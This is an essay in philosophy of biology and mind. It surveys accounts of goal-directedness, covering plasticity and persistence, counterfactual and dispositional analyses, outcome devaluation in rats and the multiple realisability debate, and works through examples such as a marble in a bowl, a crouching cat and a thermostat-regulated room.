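The principle has two drawbacks. It excludes the snake whose strike is too fast to correct, unless aiming beforehand is enough to satisfy it. It also requires looking inside the system, so goals can't be identified from behaviour alone. Okasha thinks the difficulty is general, and that no version of the systems view can exclude the marble, pick out a single goal and allow for goals that the system never reaches.

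### Describing starts more finely than ends

The marble suggests that the definition may be too broad. Andrew Woodfield argued in 1976 that any causal process will look plastic if an observer describes its start in more detail than its end, which would leave the definition empty. Kodaj illustrates this with a defective rat that finds the food from one starting position and wanders aimlessly from hundreds of others. Moving one molecule at the successful start gives a second starting state that leads to the food, and moving others gives millions.

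Kodaj replies that the observer must describe the start and the end at the same level of detail. The defective rat then has one start and one end in a coarse description, or millions of each in a molecular one. Either way, the trick no longer produces many starts with a single end.

The rule is incomplete because it doesn't say how finely to distinguish end states. If we distinguish them molecule by molecule, even a healthy rat loses its plasticity, since no two of its runs end with every molecule in the same place. It is better to compare the spread of the starting points with the spread of the end points, measured in the same units. The healthy rat may enter at points metres apart, but its runs all end within a few centimetres of the food. The defective rat's successful starting points differ by less than its end points do. This comparison fits Kodaj's own wording, that moderate changes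 to the initial state make virtually no difference to the final one. It answers Woodfield but doesn't rule out the marble, whose starting points are far apart compared with where it comes to rest.

### A rock that takes the fastest path

Judging a system by its route instead of its outcome is also difficult. In 2006 John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan tried to define precisely what it would mean for a rock to seek the centre of the Earth, as in Aristotelian physics. Their first idea, as Kodaj presents it, is that the rock takes a path that gets it to the centre at least as fast as any other available path. But if there is a bucket in the way, the fastest path to the centre goes round it, while a real rock would fall in and so fail to meet the definition.

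Their revised condition is local. At every moment, the rock follows the path that, for some period afterwards, takes it towards its goal faster than any other path the constraints allow. Going round the bucket would mean moving sideways for a while, so the condition correctly predicts that the rock falls straight into it.

Kodaj's counterexample is an imaginary Moon Stone. Every five seconds it jumps instantly towards the Moon, covering 99.9 per cent of the remaining distance, or all of it once it is within a kilometre. If it starts about 376,000 kilometres from the Moon's surface, it is roughly 376 kilometres away after one jump, less than half a kilometre away after two, and on the Moon after three. Between jumps it satisfies the revised condition and falls towards the centre of the Earth. The condition therefore implies that the stone is directed at the centre of the Earth throughout those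 intervals, even though its goal, if it has one, is plainly the Moon.

A reviewer objected that no stone could move like this. Kodaj replies that physical impossibility doesn't matter if the condition is meant to capture what goal-directedness is in every possible case. He adds that real stones violate the condition anyway, as one released at the International Space Station would. His more ordinary examples are more persuasive. A king who wants to conquer Prussia may do better by waiting, and a foetus doesn't become a baby as fast as chemistry permits.

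The rat gives another reason to reject Hawthorne and Nolan's condition. To get round a blocked passage, it often has to move away from the food. A creature that always took the locally fastest path would stay pressed against the barrier, as the rock does in the bucket. The condition therefore counts behaviour that fails the barrier test as goal-directed, and it would exclude some of the detours that make the rat look goal-directed.

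### Does the outcome have to be good for something?

Bedau thinks all attempts to add another condition about a system's organisation miss the relevant difference. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and people who use a steam engine benefit from its governor, but a pendulum's coming to rest need not benefit anyone. He proposes that a system is goal-directed only if its behaviour is appropriately connected to something's good.

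He counts a behaviour as "good for" something only if that thing has interests of its own, regardless of what anyone else cares about, and the behaviour promotes them. Water is good for a plant in this sense. The inflow that sustains a whirlpool in a draining bath is not good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off. A marble doesn't have a goal just because someone cares whether it returns to the bottom of a bowl.

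Bedau supports the proposal by imagining a creature with a marble-and-bowl organ that helps it balance, and people who use a marble and bowl to measure how stable a surface is. In both cases the marble rolls exactly as it did in the original example, but it is now part of a goal-directed system. Bedau argues that the complexity of the surrounding system doesn't explain the difference, because a complicated solar system could also contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would need to have a goal.

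The example shows that a benefit can give the marble a function, but it is less clear that the marble acquires a goal. Bedau claims only that it becomes part of a goal-directed system. The creature was already trying to keep its balance, and the people were already trying to measure a surface. Tugby makes a similar point about coat pegs, which have functions when people use them but are too simple to have goals. Even if value explains how a part gets its function, the whole creature may not need value to have a goal.

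Harmful and pointless goals are the obvious test. Kodaj uses them against a stronger thesis that Bedau defends in another paper, on which something does F in order to G only if it does F because F contributes to G and G is good. One of Kodaj's examples, human history conceived as a march towards catastrophe, is weak because anyone who doubts that history has a goal can reject it. His other example is Steve, who decides for no particular reason to count the blades of grass in his garden. Steve clearly has a goal, and reaching it does no good.

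Bedau's proposal about goal-directed systems is more cautious. He offers value as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, and allows that an appropriate person might only believe that the system is of value, or intend it to be. He could say that Steve must see something worthwhile in counting or he wouldn't do it. But if setting out to do something is enough to show that a person values it, an observer infers the value from the goal and can't use it to find out whether there is a goal.

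Harmful cases are harder still when no suitable agent believes the behaviour does good. An insect that flies towards a light has a goal in Mayr's broad sense, even when the light is a flame. Bedau might reply that flying towards lights usually benefits insects, but the condition would then concern the history or normal circumstances of a kind of behaviour. Tugby reports a case from Rosenblueth and Wiener in which a weapon plastically and persistently pursues targets its designers never intended. The designers may have believed the weapon would do some good, but not by hitting those targets. Value therefore seems a better guide to why people build or keep such systems than to whether a particular one has a goal.

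Bedau has a reasonable answer to the further worry that a condition about value makes goals subjective. His theory only links goals to values, so goals are as objective as values turn out to be. Whether water makes a plant healthier is also much less controversial than whether an action is just.

### A sharp line or a scale

Nagel wanted a sharp line because he thought that without one, almost every process would count as goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous. Others have been willing to include the marble. Tugby reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener counted a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed, and he asks why the marble shouldn't qualify to a lower degree than a homing missile. He doubts that the counterexamples can settle much, because they rely on intuitions about what the term covers.

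McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, argue that goal-directedness comes in degrees, that it rises with the complexity of a system's organisation, and that even the marble has some. They measure this complexity by counting how many levels of structure are nested inside one another and how many such hierarchies run in parallel. The marble is an object in a gravitational field, with no relevant internal structure. A bacterium following a food gradient has a little internal nesting. A dung beetle has much more. It uses the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile, before other beetles can steal the ball. It also has separate systems for steering round obstacles, detecting smells, growing, and regulating its body chemistry.

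McShea and Babcock reject a sharp line between living and non-living things. They argue that anyone who draws one has to explain why teleology would have appeared exactly when life did. Their scale also answers Nagel's worry about superfluity, since a property that nearly everything has, such as temperature, can still be informative if things have it to very different degrees.

However, complexity is a questionable unit for the scale. Bedau's absurd pendulum has many parts nested in larger arrangements, but none of them makes it better at returning to rest. The behavioural scores that McShea developed with Lee can also reverse the ranking by structure, which rates a bacterium as more goal-directed than a marble. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl of syrup never moves away from the bottom, so it would score a perfect 1 for persistence, whereas Lee and McShea's bacteria scored barely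 above 0.

Nagel suggested a more useful scale, on which directive organisation increases with the range of changes a system can correct for. The marble can withstand a breeze, the regulated room can correct for a frost, and the rat has several ways past an obstacle. These ranges differ in kind as well as size, so no single number will rank every system. On this scale it matters little whether the word "goal-directed" first applies to the marble or to the thermostat, because people who disagree about that can still agree on what each system corrects for and how. Bedau disagrees with them about more than the word, because on his view two systems could correct for the same changes in the same ways and only one of them have a goal.

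## Work out which goal it is, even when the system fails

So far, the observer has chosen the goal state in advance and watched the system reach it at least some of the time. But much behaviour never reaches its goal. Tugby takes up the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Most people would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but an observer who watches all day will not see it catch one.

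The cat raises two difficulties for the system-property theory. If having a goal means reaching an outcome by various routes and despite disturbances, a cat that catches nothing seems to have no goal. Lowell Nissen called definitions of this kind "trial and success" theories because they make no allowance for failure. Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the behaviour leads to the goal, as Scheffler noted, but then nothing in his definition makes the mouse the goal, since crouching is just as consistent with waiting for a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. If the behaviour fits two goals equally well, a theory that equates goals with patterns of behaviour leaves no further fact about which one the cat has, so the difficulty is not just that the observer lacks knowledge.

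Nagel could not identify the cat's goal by saying that it intends to catch a mouse, because he wanted to explain goals without relying on other notions of purpose, and because his theory also had to cover tadpoles and steam engines. If this cat, or others like it, caught mice after crouching on other days, those successes can help identify an unlucky cat's goal, but a kind of system that never succeeds has no such record. Even for the cat, the record doesn't show which earlier successes to compare with today's failure, because crouching cats have also caught birds.

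### Systems that miss in a regular way

The cat fails because it has no target within reach. The light-seeking machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues described has one, but it swings ever more widely until it misses. The room whose heater reads the thermometer only once an hour fails in the same way as the machine. With 0 degrees outside, its hourly temperatures might be about 19, 22, 16 and 28, and an observer who saw only these might conclude that the room has no goal temperature.

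The heater's output is more informative. It is about 2,900 watts in the first hour, 200 in the second and 5,600 in the third. Keeping the room at 20 degrees would take 2,000 watts, and the heater gives more than that after every reading below 20 and less after every reading above it. Because the correction changes direction at 20, an observer can identify that as the goal temperature even though the room never settles there. Bedau notes that supporters of Nagel's approach require only that a system approach its goal or oscillate around it. The room oscillates around 20, although its swings keep growing.

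A system that always misses on the same side is harder to interpret. Suppose that the heater reads the thermometer continuously, but the thermometer reads five degrees too high. When the room is at *T* degrees, the heater responds as though it were at *T* + 5, and with 0 outside the balance becomes

2,000 + 900(20 − (*T* + 5)) = 100*T*, so *T* = 15.5.

When it is −10 outside, the room settles at 14.5. It therefore holds a temperature of about 15 degrees just as persistently as the room with a sound thermometer holds 20. An engineer would say that it is failing to reach 20, but by Nagel's definition it is succeeding at 15. Bedau objects more generally that a defective system is plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state, so the theory gives it the wrong goal. Nagel could accept this and say that the fault has changed the room's goal, but then a system that goes wrong consistently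 enough never counts as failing.

### If a mouse had appeared

The usual repair is to consider what the system would have done in other circumstances. The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have caught one, adjusting its movements as necessary, had a mouse come out of the hole. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. It doesn't require a real mouse, and it doesn't mention goals or intentions. Tugby thinks a definition like this is the best hope for reducing goals to mechanism, but that it will probably fail, because philosophers tried the same approach with dispositions such as fragility and ran into counterexamples. The definition "a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck" has several kinds of exception, and each has a counterpart for goals.

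Sometimes the test destroys what it is meant to detect. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a device, the "electro-fink", that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Tugby adapts the idea to the cat. Suppose that, the moment a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer it salmon and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat would not have caught the mouse, but until then it was crouching in order to catch one. Nissen had used similar cases against Nagel in 1981. In one, a person wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. In another, a person sets out to lift a heavy weight but would immediately pull a muscle. The second case differs slightly because someone with a pulled muscle may still want to lift the weight and have lost only the ability.

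In 1997 David Lewis proposed a way round such cases for dispositions. Devices like Martin's work by changing the internal property that the disposition depends on, so Lewis added the condition that the object keeps that property for long enough. For the cat, the definition would then be that if a mouse had appeared, and the cat had kept certain psychological and physical properties for long enough, the cat would have caught it. The salmon is no longer a counterexample, since it works by changing the cat. Tugby doesn't ask which properties the cat has to keep, because he thinks the definition fails anyway. But the question matters, because if the answer is "whichever properties make up its wanting a mouse", the definition of the goal already contains the goal. A reductionist would have to specify those properties in terms of the cat's nerves and muscles.

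In other cases the system stays the same, but something outside it prevents success. A pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can stop the reaction by absorbing radiation. Alexander Bird used this example against Lewis in 1998, because the rods don't seem to change the uranium's own properties. Similarly, a pane of glass across the mousehole would stop the cat from catching the mouse, though the cat would still see it and pounce. Lewis's condition doesn't help here, because the cat has kept all its properties.

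The last group of cases illustrates the opposite error, attributing a goal that the system doesn't have. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but would break if struck, because it makes a noise that someone nearby hates so much that he would tear it apart. Douglas Ehring's example from 1984 is a bird of prey that systematically misses its aim and usually wounds its victims instead of killing them. The bird does and would wound its victims, although its goal is to kill them. Scheffler's cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the same test that makes the mouse its goal implies that it is crouching in order to get cream.

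Ehring stipulates that the bird's goal is to kill, but a real observer would need evidence, which the bird's next actions could provide. Okasha reports Ernst Mayr's view that reaching the endpoint of a goal-directed process causes the process to stop. If the bird keeps striking wounded prey but leaves dead prey alone, then wounding is not the endpoint. So although the bird is a counterexample to a definition based on a single counterfactual, a longer list of counterfactuals might still identify its goal. The stopping test works for hunting but not for regulation, since a system that holds a steady temperature never finishes.

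In 1976 Woodfield considered a broader condition on Braithwaite's behalf, though it was not his own view. The condition is that the behaviour would have led to the goal if there had been no obstacles. This deals with the pane of glass, but we need to know what counts as an obstacle, and we could never list them all. If an obstacle is anything that would prevent the outcome, the condition amounts only to the claim that the cat would catch a mouse unless something prevented it. That is trivially true, and so is the claim that the cat would climb the chimney unless something prevented it. Asking what the cat would do in ideal conditions doesn't help either, because the ideal conditions for catching mice are not ideal for getting cream, so we would have to know the goal first.

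Tugby doesn't claim to have ruled out every counterfactual definition. He prefers to say that the goal is a real power of the system and makes the counterfactuals true, instead of being defined by them. Whether or not he is right, a counterfactual with exceptions can still be good evidence of a goal. A rash is evidence of measles even though some people with measles have no rash and some rashes have other causes.

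### Counting successes

A definition could allow for some exceptions. In 2008 David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where those circumstances hold. Tugby calls this one of the more promising recent accounts of dispositions, and it is easy to apply to the cat example.

Imagine 200 situations that differ in the light, the noise, the other animals nearby and what the owner is doing. The cat is crouching at the hole in all of them. Put a mouse into each situation, and suppose that the cat would catch it in 150. Then replace the mouse with a bowl of cream, and suppose that the cat would reach the cream in 180. The proportions are

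mouse: 150/200 = 0.75, and cream: 180/200 = 0.90.

The salmon and the pane of glass are now only two of the 50 situations where the mouse gets away. They are no longer counterexamples, and nobody has to define an obstacle. If a suitable proportion means more than half, the cat is disposed both to catch mice and to reach cream, which is surely correct.

But the count doesn't show what the crouching is for, because choosing the outcome with the higher proportion would give the wrong answer, cream. It helps to count again with the cat behaving differently. Suppose the cat were lying on the sofa and would catch the mouse in only 20 of the 200 situations, but would still reach the cream in 180. Crouching makes the difference in 130 situations for the mouse and in none for the cream, which is a good reason to think the cat is crouching to catch a mouse.

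This comparison works only when the behaviour makes the goal more likely. A gambler who blows on a die to get a six has the same one-in-six chance if he doesn't blow, but a six is still his goal. The comparison can also favour outcomes that nobody would call goals. For example, crouching at the hole makes the cat more likely to get dust on its whiskers.

The proportions also depend on how the observer divides up the situations. Suppose the observer splits each of the 50 failures into three more detailed situations. The cat now catches the mouse in 150 situations out of 300, which is exactly half, so it no longer passes. This is Woodfield's old trick of describing one part of a process more finely than another. Splitting each success into three as well brings the proportion back to 0.75 (450 out of 600), but there may be no natural way to divide successes and failures equally finely.

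Weighting each situation by how likely it is would solve that problem, because the parts of a divided situation would share its weight. But then whether the cat has the goal depends on where it lives. In a house where the owner is very likely to bring salmon, the cat might catch the mouse in only a third of cases, so it would lose the goal by moving there. We would need a separate argument to settle whether goals can depend on surroundings in this way. And if a "suitable" proportion is whatever gives the right answer for each example, this account is as trivial as Woodfield's condition. Tugby notes that Barbara Vetter raised a triviality worry about this account in 2011.

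### Outcomes that occur together

A successful system's goal can also be hard to identify, because reaching one outcome usually brings others with it. Kodaj considers a rat that always touches the food with its snout before eating and always defecates afterwards. Any behaviour that is plastic and persistent with respect to eating is then also plastic and persistent with respect to touching the food and defecating. He replies that touching the food is plausibly part of the goal of eating it. Defecating is a separate event, which an experimenter could prevent while still letting the rat eat.

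The experimenter needs to separate eating from defecating and see which one the rat works to bring about. Showing that one can occur without the other isn't enough. A rat fed through a tube would defecate without eating, but that wouldn't show that eating had never been its goal. If the rat goes through the maze for food whether or not defecation will follow, but doesn't go through it when defecation would follow and there is no food, then food is the better candidate for the goal.

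Some accompaniments cannot be removed. The rat's heart is always beating when it eats, and the food always exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the rat. Kodaj would disregard such background conditions because they are present whatever the rat does. He adds that fragility has the same problem, since the pieces of a broken glass always attract one another slightly, but nobody thinks a glass is disposed to break for the sake of that attraction. He admits that the exact solution is far from obvious. Comparing different behaviours, as with the cat on the sofa, gives at least part of the solution, because the rat's heart would also beat if the rat stayed where it was.

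Separating the outcome from the signal that the system uses to detect it is harder. In the regulated room, the air and the thermometer are normally both near 20 degrees. If a lamp warms the thermometer by five degrees, the heater keeps the reading at 20.5 degrees while the air settles at 15.5, as happened with the faulty thermometer. The goal may have been the reading all along, with the warm air as a by-product, or it may have been warm air, in which case the lamp made the system fail.

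Both descriptions fit the trial. To identify the goal, the observer must decide which trials are failures, but that requires already knowing the goal. Wright's experiment with the plankton has the same ambiguity. If the plankton follow the lamps, their goal may be constant light, or they may be using light as a guide to something else.

A system's goal is easier to identify when the system can detect the outcome in more than one way. If a rat with a blocked nose still finds the food by sight, and in the dark finds it by memory, then all its successes involve the food, but no single smell, sight or memory. A room with one thermometer provides no such evidence. A second thermometer on the opposite wall, and a heater that ignores whichever reading suddenly jumps, would strengthen the case that the system controls the air temperature.

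### When several goals are right

Asking which goal a system has can also mislead, because it may have more than one. In an example from *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), a rat heading for a large piece of cheese can take one detour for a small blue piece or another for a small pink piece. Averaging the two routes could send it straight to the large piece and past both small ones, so a rat that wants all three has to plan a new route. An observer who assumed the rat wanted only the large piece would see its detours as inefficient, when they are evidence of its other goals.

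Some differences between proposed goals are only differences in notation. Abel and Ho discuss theories that represent a goal by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Suppose one description of a cat gives a mouse 10, cream 4 and nothing 0, and another multiplies every number by 3 and adds 5, giving 35, 17 and 5. Both descriptions rank every gamble between these outcomes in the same order, so no choice the cat makes could be evidence for one over the other. On Abel and Ho's view, the two mean the same thing, so an observer who can't choose between them has missed nothing. Swapping the numbers for the mouse and the cream, however, would describe a cat with different preferences.

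### A representation inside the system

Perhaps something in the cat's head determines its goal. Frederick Adams in 1979 and R. J. Faber in 1986 explored the idea that every goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal state, and that this representation determines the goal even if the system never reaches it. The proposal deals with the empty mousehole, which was a particular problem for feedback theories because an absent mouse sends no signals. In Adams's version, the system compares its present state with its own representation of the target, so the target doesn't have to exist.

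The proposal also gives the answer an engineer would want for the room with the faulty thermometer. Adams suggested that the position of a thermostat's dial could represent its target, so if the dial is set to 20 and the room stays at 15.5, the room is failing to reach its goal.

Tugby objects that it is hard to see how simple systems could literally contain representations. A thermostat's dial means 20 degrees to the person who reads it, but the theory requires the dial to have a meaning within the thermostat even when nobody reads it. Ehring argued in 1984 that the proposal leads to circularity, and the dial shows how this could happen. The same dial position could represent air at 20 degrees or a metal strip bent to a certain angle. If it represents air at 20 degrees because that is what the system is trying to achieve, then the goal explains the representation, so the representation can't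 also explain the goal. The manufacturer's intentions would settle which of the two the dial represents, but those intentions are purposive too, and this solution isn't available for the cat, which has no manufacturer.

The circle is easier to avoid with a cat than with a thermostat. If the same pattern of brain activity occurs when the cat sees, smells or hears a mouse and when it crouches at the hole, we have some reason to say that the pattern represents mice, and this reason doesn't depend on what the crouching is for. We would still have to show that the pattern controls the crouching, since a cat might think of mice while waiting for something else.

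### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists can test whether an animal's behaviour depends on a representation of its outcome without finding that representation in the brain. They make the outcome less attractive and see whether the behaviour changes. This method, called outcome devaluation or reward devaluation, tests for goal-directedness in the narrow sense, which Mayr called purposive.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the method with rats in the early 1980s. In experiments published in 1981, hungry rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind whether or not they pressed it. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned pellets by letting them eat some and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. They gave other rats an aversion to the free pellets in the same way. Finally, they gave the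 rats the lever again but delivered no pellets at all. The rats with an aversion to the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

Both groups had been ill, so illness alone couldn't account for the difference. Pressing the lever produced nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that it now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing the lever led to these pellets, and that these pellets were now repulsive.

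The rats also failed in the last stage, since none got a pellet by pressing, but the experiment still showed which of two foods they had been pressing for. The same method could in principle be used on Scheffler's cat. If the cat stopped crouching at mouseholes after mice had made it ill, but still ran to cream, that would be strong evidence that it had been crouching to catch mice.

To illustrate devaluation, Abel and Ho describe a rat in a maze and an experimenter who moves its water to a new place. They say that if the rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, researchers take this as evidence of a goal representation. The pellets are a cleaner test, because moving the water changes where a thirsty rat has to go but not how much the water is worth to it.

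The amount of training matters because practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets, but not in rats that had earned 500. The heavily trained rats kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Their pressing was no longer goal-directed in the narrow sense, but an observer who watched only the training would have seen both groups press the lever and eat the pellets.

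A negative result does not rule out a goal in the broader sense. A thermostat keeps heating a room after everyone has left, because how it works doesn't depend on whether anyone values the warmth, but it still compensates for the cold. Similarly, a heavily trained rat might push aside a block of wood to reach the lever. It would then be persistent in pressing the lever, even though it no longer pressed it to get the food.

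## Check that the steps have different physical realisers, and explain why they lead to one result

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may use its left paw one day and its right paw the next, and the nerve cells that store what it learned may change in between. Saying that the rat gets food "in many ways" can mean three things.

Having "different physical realisers" can mean plasticity, as when a rat reaches food by turning left in a maze on Monday and by climbing a hurdle on Tuesday. It can also mean that different physical states realise the same step in different systems. Two rats may both turn left because they remember where the food is, although the memory consists of different connections in each brain. Or it can mean that different physical states realise the same step in one system at different times, as when a rat remembers the way all year while its brain slowly changes.

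A left turn causes the rat to arrive at the food a few seconds later. The connections in its brain make up the memory at that moment, so they don't cause it. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, likewise treats realisation as a relation at a single time, and so not a causal one. An observer has to fix the list of steps before counting routes or realisers, because the same movements can count as either. A left turn and a climb are different routes if the steps are "turning left" and "climbing", but different realisers if the step is "heading for the food".

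A system can have a goal without different realisers for any of its steps. The regulated room always detects the cold with the same thermometer and responds with the same heater, yet it is plastic and persistent. Different realisers matter if we claim that a rat and an octopus share a goal, because their nervous systems are so unlike that the same step must have a different realiser in each. They also matter if we claim that a rat kept its goal while its brain changed, which requires different realisers in one system at different times. Both claims bear on reduction, because a goal that stays the same while the mechanism changes doesn't seem to be identical to the mechanism.

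### From pain to the special sciences

That argument began as one about pain. Some philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s held that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts Hilary Putnam's 1967 objection that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain although their brains differ greatly. If pain were identical to one physical-chemical kind of state, all these animals would have to be in that state when, and only when, they were in pain. So would any other creature that could feel pain under the laws of nature, perhaps including a silicon robot. Putnam thought this almost certainly false. Because the theory was supposed to cover all mental states, a single one with different realisers would refute it.

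In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument from identity to reduction, and from psychology to the other "special sciences", meaning the sciences other than physics. He accepted that every event these sciences describe is physical. Even so, two people's beliefs can belong to one psychological type but to different physical types. To reduce a psychological law to physics, a scientist would have to link each psychological type to a physical one. If the psychological type has many realisers, the only candidate is a list of them joined by "or", and Fodor doubted that such a list would name a natural kind or appear in any law of physics.

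But physicists have reduced temperature even though it has many realisers. The molecules of a gas at 20 degrees can move in endlessly many ways, and their motion changes from moment to moment, but their average kinetic energy is the same in every case. Temperature is something else in a solid or a vacuum, so each has a separate reduction. David Lewis suggested in 1969 that pain could have separate reductions too. It could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs without contradiction, just as the winning lottery number can be 03 one week and 61 another.

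Lewis's suggestion works less well when realisers vary within one individual. Ronald Endicott pointed to evidence that different brain structures can serve the same function after injury or during development. Carrie Figdor pointed to scans in which one person's active brain areas differ between performances of the same task. If pain needed a separate reduction for each person at each moment, no reduction would help a scientist predict the next case. It is unclear how often realisers vary in this way. Critics reply that functions recovered after brain damage are usually much worse than before, so they may not be the same functions.

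### Kim's dilemma and two replies

In 1992 Jaegwon Kim asked what scientists could learn about a kind whose realisers have nothing in common. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block 1996) explains his reasoning with a medical example. Suppose that 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis have taken ibuprofen and all have improved. Their records are good evidence that the next arthritis patient will improve. All these patients also have "arthritis or lupus". If that were a proper scientific category, the same records would be good evidence that ibuprofen helps anyone in it, including people with lupus, about whom the records contain no information. So "arthritis or lupus" is not projectible, which means that the cases examined so far are no guide to the next one.

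Kim applied this to pain. A creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the states that realise pain. If those states share a physical property that supports predictions, pain may be reducible to it. If they don't, evidence about some of the states doesn't support predictions about the others, as with "arthritis or lupus". The same is then true of pain, because it covers exactly the same cases. Kim thought the states share no such property, so there can be laws of human pain, or of pain in some narrower group with a common realiser, but not of pain in general. The same dilemma applies to goals. Either food-seeking in rats and in octopuses has something physical in common, or what biologists learn about it in rats is no guide to octopuses.

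Block replies that the realisers of a complex state probably have something in common, because natural laws limit the ways of building a thing that fits a given description. He calls this the Disney Principle. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but the laws of nature don't allow anything built like a teacup to do so. Natural selection, learning and conscious design also push systems towards similar solutions.

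Creatures with different realisers can therefore share some properties and not others. The psychologist Roger Shepard found that the tendency to treat a new thing like a familiar one declines exponentially as the two become less alike, both in pigeons seeing colours and in people hearing Morse code. He also showed that a good engineer would design creatures this way, so we can expect the same curve in the next species we study. By contrast, some pilots in the unpressurised planes of the Second World War felt pain from old dental work done without anaesthetic. This is probably a quirk of human wiring, so it is a poor guide to pain in octopuses. Block concludes that whether pain is a scientific kind is a matter of degree and depends on which properties we want to predict.

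With this argument, Block answers Kim's claim that pain supports no general laws, but he also concedes something to Kim, because the similarities Block relies on are between the realisers, even if some are very abstract. Block admits that nobody knows how tight the constraints are, and therefore how far Kim is wrong.

Sober mainly criticises Putnam and Fodor, but he also objects to the preference for narrow categories like "human pain", which he says values depth and ignores breadth. He thinks Putnam made the opposite mistake. Putnam's example was a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, that fits through a one-inch square hole but not a round hole one inch across. Putnam thought the shapes and sizes explain this, and the positions of the particles explain it very badly or not at all. Sober replies that the particles do explain it, unlike the peg's colour, and that how much detail someone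 wants is a matter of taste. General explanations are plainly useful in evolutionary biology, where biologists use fitness to explain the spread of many different traits that have no common physical basis.

Details can also improve predictions. Sober imagines that cigarettes contain one of two carcinogens. Suppose that one gives smokers a 20 per cent chance of lung cancer and the other a 10 per cent chance, and that 30 per cent of smokers inhale the more dangerous one. Then

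probability of cancer given smoking = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.13.

The overall figure is correct, but it isn't the risk from either carcinogen. Similarly, a rat's success rate in finding food may be an average of one rate when it uses smell and another when it uses memory.

Sober also thinks that a list of realisers can explain a higher-level law. Suppose a higher-level state P always consists in one of the states A1, A2 and so on, each A leads to the corresponding B, and each B realises Q. Then P leads to Q. Fodor objected that the premises contain "or", but Sober finds that the derivation removes the mystery for him. The derivation shows that the law holds, but it assumes without explaining that every A leads to some realiser of Q, and that is surprising if the A's are really different.

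### Differences that don't count

Before explaining why different realisers have the same effect, we need to check that they are different. In 2000 Lawrence Shapiro pointed out that two corkscrews of different colours are not two realisations of a corkscrew, because colour doesn't affect how they pull corks. The same is true if one is steel and the other aluminium, provided that both are rigid enough. He then posed a dilemma. If two realisers share the properties that produce the effect, they are not really different. If they share few or none of them, they will have few laws in common, and those will be "numbingly dull", like the law that all mousetraps can catch mice.

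Shapiro later developed a stricter test with Thomas Polger. Two systems must perform the same function in different ways, and those differences must contribute to their performing the same function. In one of their test cases, researchers redirected the visual nerves of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could still see, but not as well as ordinary ferrets. Polger and Shapiro say this is not a genuine case of multiple realisation, because the ferrets' vision differed along with their brains. They accept that genuine cases exist but think they are too rare to threaten a modest theory that identifies mental states with brain states.

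Mazviita Chirimuuta worries that this test would exclude many cases in which a living system keeps functioning despite changes to its parts. Such cases matter for goals because compensation is rarely perfect. The regulated room, for instance, runs slightly cold in a frost but stays within G. The range of G, fixed in advance, is also a reasonable standard for comparing realisers. If a rewired ferret found its food as reliably as an ordinary ferret, the two brains would realise the same step towards food, even if the animals performed differently on an eye test.

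Weiskopf's *The functional unity of special science kinds* describes a case that is harder to dismiss. Many eyes sharpen edges by lateral inhibition, in which a brightly lit receptor dampens the signals from its neighbours. In a horseshoe crab, this depends on a tangle of nerve branches that use histamine as a chemical messenger. In a mammal, it depends on orderly layers of different cell types, with a different messenger. Engineers have also built silicon retinas whose circuits do the same job without chemical messengers. A substance that blocks the release of such messengers has no effect on a silicon retina, so the mechanisms differ in how they work, not just in what they are made of.

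The common effect also supports more than a dull law. Horseshoe crabs, cats and primates all see Mach bands, the illusory light and dark stripes at the edges of a gradual change in brightness. The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, though Weiskopf notes that this is disputed. Shapiro takes lateral inhibition as evidence that there are only a few ways to build an eye. Weiskopf replies that many of the constraints concern how the parts are organised, which leaves room for different parts. His example doesn't show that such cases are common, but it suggests a test, which is to find an intervention that stops one realiser from producing the effect but leaves the other working.

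### Why unlike causes should agree

Papineau (1993) argues in *Philosophical Naturalism* that when realisers really differ, we need an explanation of why they have the same effect. In his example, everyone who eats nothing but reheated Brussels sprouts develops inflamed ankles and knees. Nutritionists find that the sprouts give one person a virus that settles in the joints, another person gout, and a third a deficiency that wears away cartilage, and that every new patient has a different cause. Two separate causes might be a coincidence, but an endless variety would be incredible. Yet philosophers who accept multiple realisation seem to believe something similar about the mind. They say that the sight of an ice cream produces physically different states in different people, and that all these states make people who want an ice cream reach for it.

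Gas temperature presents no such puzzle, because the average kinetic energy explains why all the different arrangements of molecules have the same effect. The marble doesn't either, because bowls of clay, steel and glass all slope towards the bottom, and the slope guides the marble there.

Some invented numbers show how large the coincidence would be. Suppose that the smell of food produces physically unlike states in five animals. Suppose also that each state, taken at random, has a 1-in-10 chance of sending its animal towards the food, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is

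(1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000.

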